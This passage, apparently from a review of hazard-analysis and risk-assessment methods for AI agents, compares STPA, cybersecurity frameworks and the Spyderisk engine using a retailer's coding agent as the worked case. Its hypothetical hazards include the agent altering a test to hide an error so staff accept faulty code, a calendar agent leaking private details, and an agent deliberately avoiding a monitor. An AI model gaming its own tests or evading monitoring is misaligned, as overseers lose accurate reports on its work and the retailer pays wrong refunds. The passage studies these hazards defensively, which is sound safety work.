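Assessors rate severity and likelihood in broad bands rather than exact figures. Reference examples, such as amounts of economic damage, help them choose consistently. They write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. If team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate. This guards against underestimating a risk, but the report card then shows a cautious view, and a retailer deciding how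 much to spend on a safeguard would also need the team's best guess.

The method deliberately favours breadth over detail. Wisakanto and colleagues intended it for the risks general-purpose AI poses to society. Users had only begun to test the workbook when the paper appeared. Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible", but those colleagues include Wisakanto.

### Whether to separate safety from security

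The case for using hazard methods on AI predates today's agents. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, March 2023) argued that AI researchers were borrowing methods from safety and security without noticing that the two fields had different aims. Safety engineers try to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security engineers try to stop people or conditions in those surroundings from harming the system. Threat modelling is a security method, so it is a poor way to look for harm the system itself causes.

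Khlaaf also objected to treating a system as safe because it does what its makers intended. A refund agent that clears every complaint within a minute, as instructed, could still bankrupt the retailer. Khlaaf recommended broader system-safety methods and borrowed an idea from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. For the refund agent, this might be orders under £200 from British customers who write in English. Without such limits, an assessor has to consider every possible use of a general-purpose model.

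Later researchers mostly kept the distinction but wanted organisations to assess both. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, pointed out that an attack on a system can start a chain of events that harms people outside it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) found that technical and policy communities still often used "safety" and "security" interchangeably. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes separate Chinese terms for the two and notes that engineers already have joint methods such as STPA-Sec. The definitions that US agencies published in October 2026 similarly distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents.

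In an opposing proposal, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommend combining three views of the problem, so that one may catch what another misses. They cite a 1961 accident in which an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb failed, and only the last prevented a detonation.

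The table summarises the three views. The last column applies them to the retailer's coding agent.

| View | Main question | Limitation, according to Ee and colleagues | In the test-editing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which safety and security activities must the organisation carry out? | Hard to set priorities or judge which threats they cover | Could require independent testing |
| Life-cycle | What must it do at each stage, from design to operation? | Can miss activities that span several stages | Could require a further check before release |
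| Threat-based | How do malicious people attack AI or misuse it? | Covers only adversaries | Nothing, because there is no adversary |

Ee and colleagues acknowledge the limits of threat lists, and two of their three views don't require an attacker. They advise starting with the functional view because NIST's AI Risk Management Framework already provides much of it. They also point to the work of Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, whose risk-management profile for general-purpose AI adapts NIST's framework for developers of such models. The centre updated the profile in 2025.

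This proposal is easier for most companies to adopt than a new safety method because their security staff already work this way. But a framework that calls for testing doesn't show which tests an agent could corrupt. A company could use the functional view to decide who must analyse hazards and when, then use STPA to analyse them.

### The costs of hazard analysis

Hazard analysis takes a lot of skilled work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The work was probably worthwhile, but a small retailer might not be able to spare the engineers.

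In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), which predates AI agents, participants who used STPA scored 12 per cent higher for effectiveness than those who listed the ways each part could fail, but took 22 minutes longer. STPA users scored 21 per cent higher than those who used fault trees, which trace a failure back through combinations of causes, but took 28 minutes longer.

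The results depend on the analysts, who have to decide which losses matter, where the system ends and who counts as a controller. Carlucci and colleagues expect that another team would produce a different set of hazards from the same documents. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests that following set steps to draw the control structure makes the results more repeatable, but it didn't compare several analysts to test this.

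A team also cannot know that its list of hazards is complete. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes a more detailed version of STPA that covers a model's development as well as its use. This version revealed hazards that ordinary STPA had missed, but it took longer and was more complicated.

Language models can reduce the work. Carlucci and colleagues used one to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they checked, and another instance to group them into 35 types. They warn that using models this way can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to these tools and identifies hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The retailer would have a similar problem if it asked a copy of its coding agent to list the ways the agent could cheat.

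### Adding hazards to an engine

An expert could put much of an STPA result into Spyderisk's knowledge base. The table shows how this might work for the coding agent.

| STPA result | Entry in the knowledge base | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A consequence, with an impact level | The retailer pays wrong refunds |
| Control structure | A matching pattern | An agent that can change the tests used to judge its work |
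| Unsafe action | A threat that needs no attacker | The agent alters a test to hide an error |
| Faulty feedback | A consequence that leads to a further threat | Test results become inaccurate, so staff accept faulty code |
| Requirement | A control strategy | A person approves changes to tests |

The engine could then search all the retailer's projects for the same arrangement, so the original analysis would be useful for more than one project. It could also find indirect access, such as when an agent has no permission to edit the test files but can run commands on the server that stores them.

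*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to turn hazards into rules that software can enforce. In its example, a user books a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. A calendar agent moves the meeting and, with no attacker involved, mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. Using STPA, the researchers derive a rule that private details of an event can't go to people who aren't attending it. Software outside the agent would check each tool call against the rule.

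To make this possible, every tool would carry labels showing what it can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A risk engine could read the same labels and fill in part of its system diagram automatically. Doshi and colleagues showed in a formal model that their rules prevented the leak in every sequence of steps up to a set length and still let the agent move meetings. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on real agents, and a wrong label would undermine the guarantee.

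Other findings would be harder to add. A second rule requires the calendar agent to email all attendees immediately after it changes an event. Spyderisk's matching patterns describe which assets and links exist, not the order in which an agent uses them, so the engine can't record that the agent finished its work before an alert arrived, though it can record that the alert was late.

The engine also handles gradual changes poorly because it treats controls as fixed. If reviewers become less careful as the agent produces more code, the rating for code review stays the same until an analyst lowers it. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measurements that could prompt a new assessment, such as the amount of agent-written code per reviewer and the age of exceptions to permission rules.

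The engine would also need a likelihood for each new threat. The bands from Wisakanto and colleagues could supply a rough starting level, but accidents and attacks need separate estimates. Qi and colleagues explain that an attacker who controls the input may be able to trigger a fault every time, even if people trigger it by accident only once in a million times. Spyderisk keeps only the more likely cause of a consequence, so it could drop the accident and keep only the attack.

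The retailer may not need to estimate a likelihood for the worst outcomes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) surveyed five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combined firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. A refund limit that the payment software enforces is such a guarantee, and the engine then only has to rank the remaining risks.

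Hazard-based methods would still fit poorly with groups of agents and with agents that work against their controls. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it isn't designed for an agent that deliberately avoids a monitor. Barrett and colleagues applied STPA to a single, simple control loop and left multi-agent and self-modifying systems for later work.
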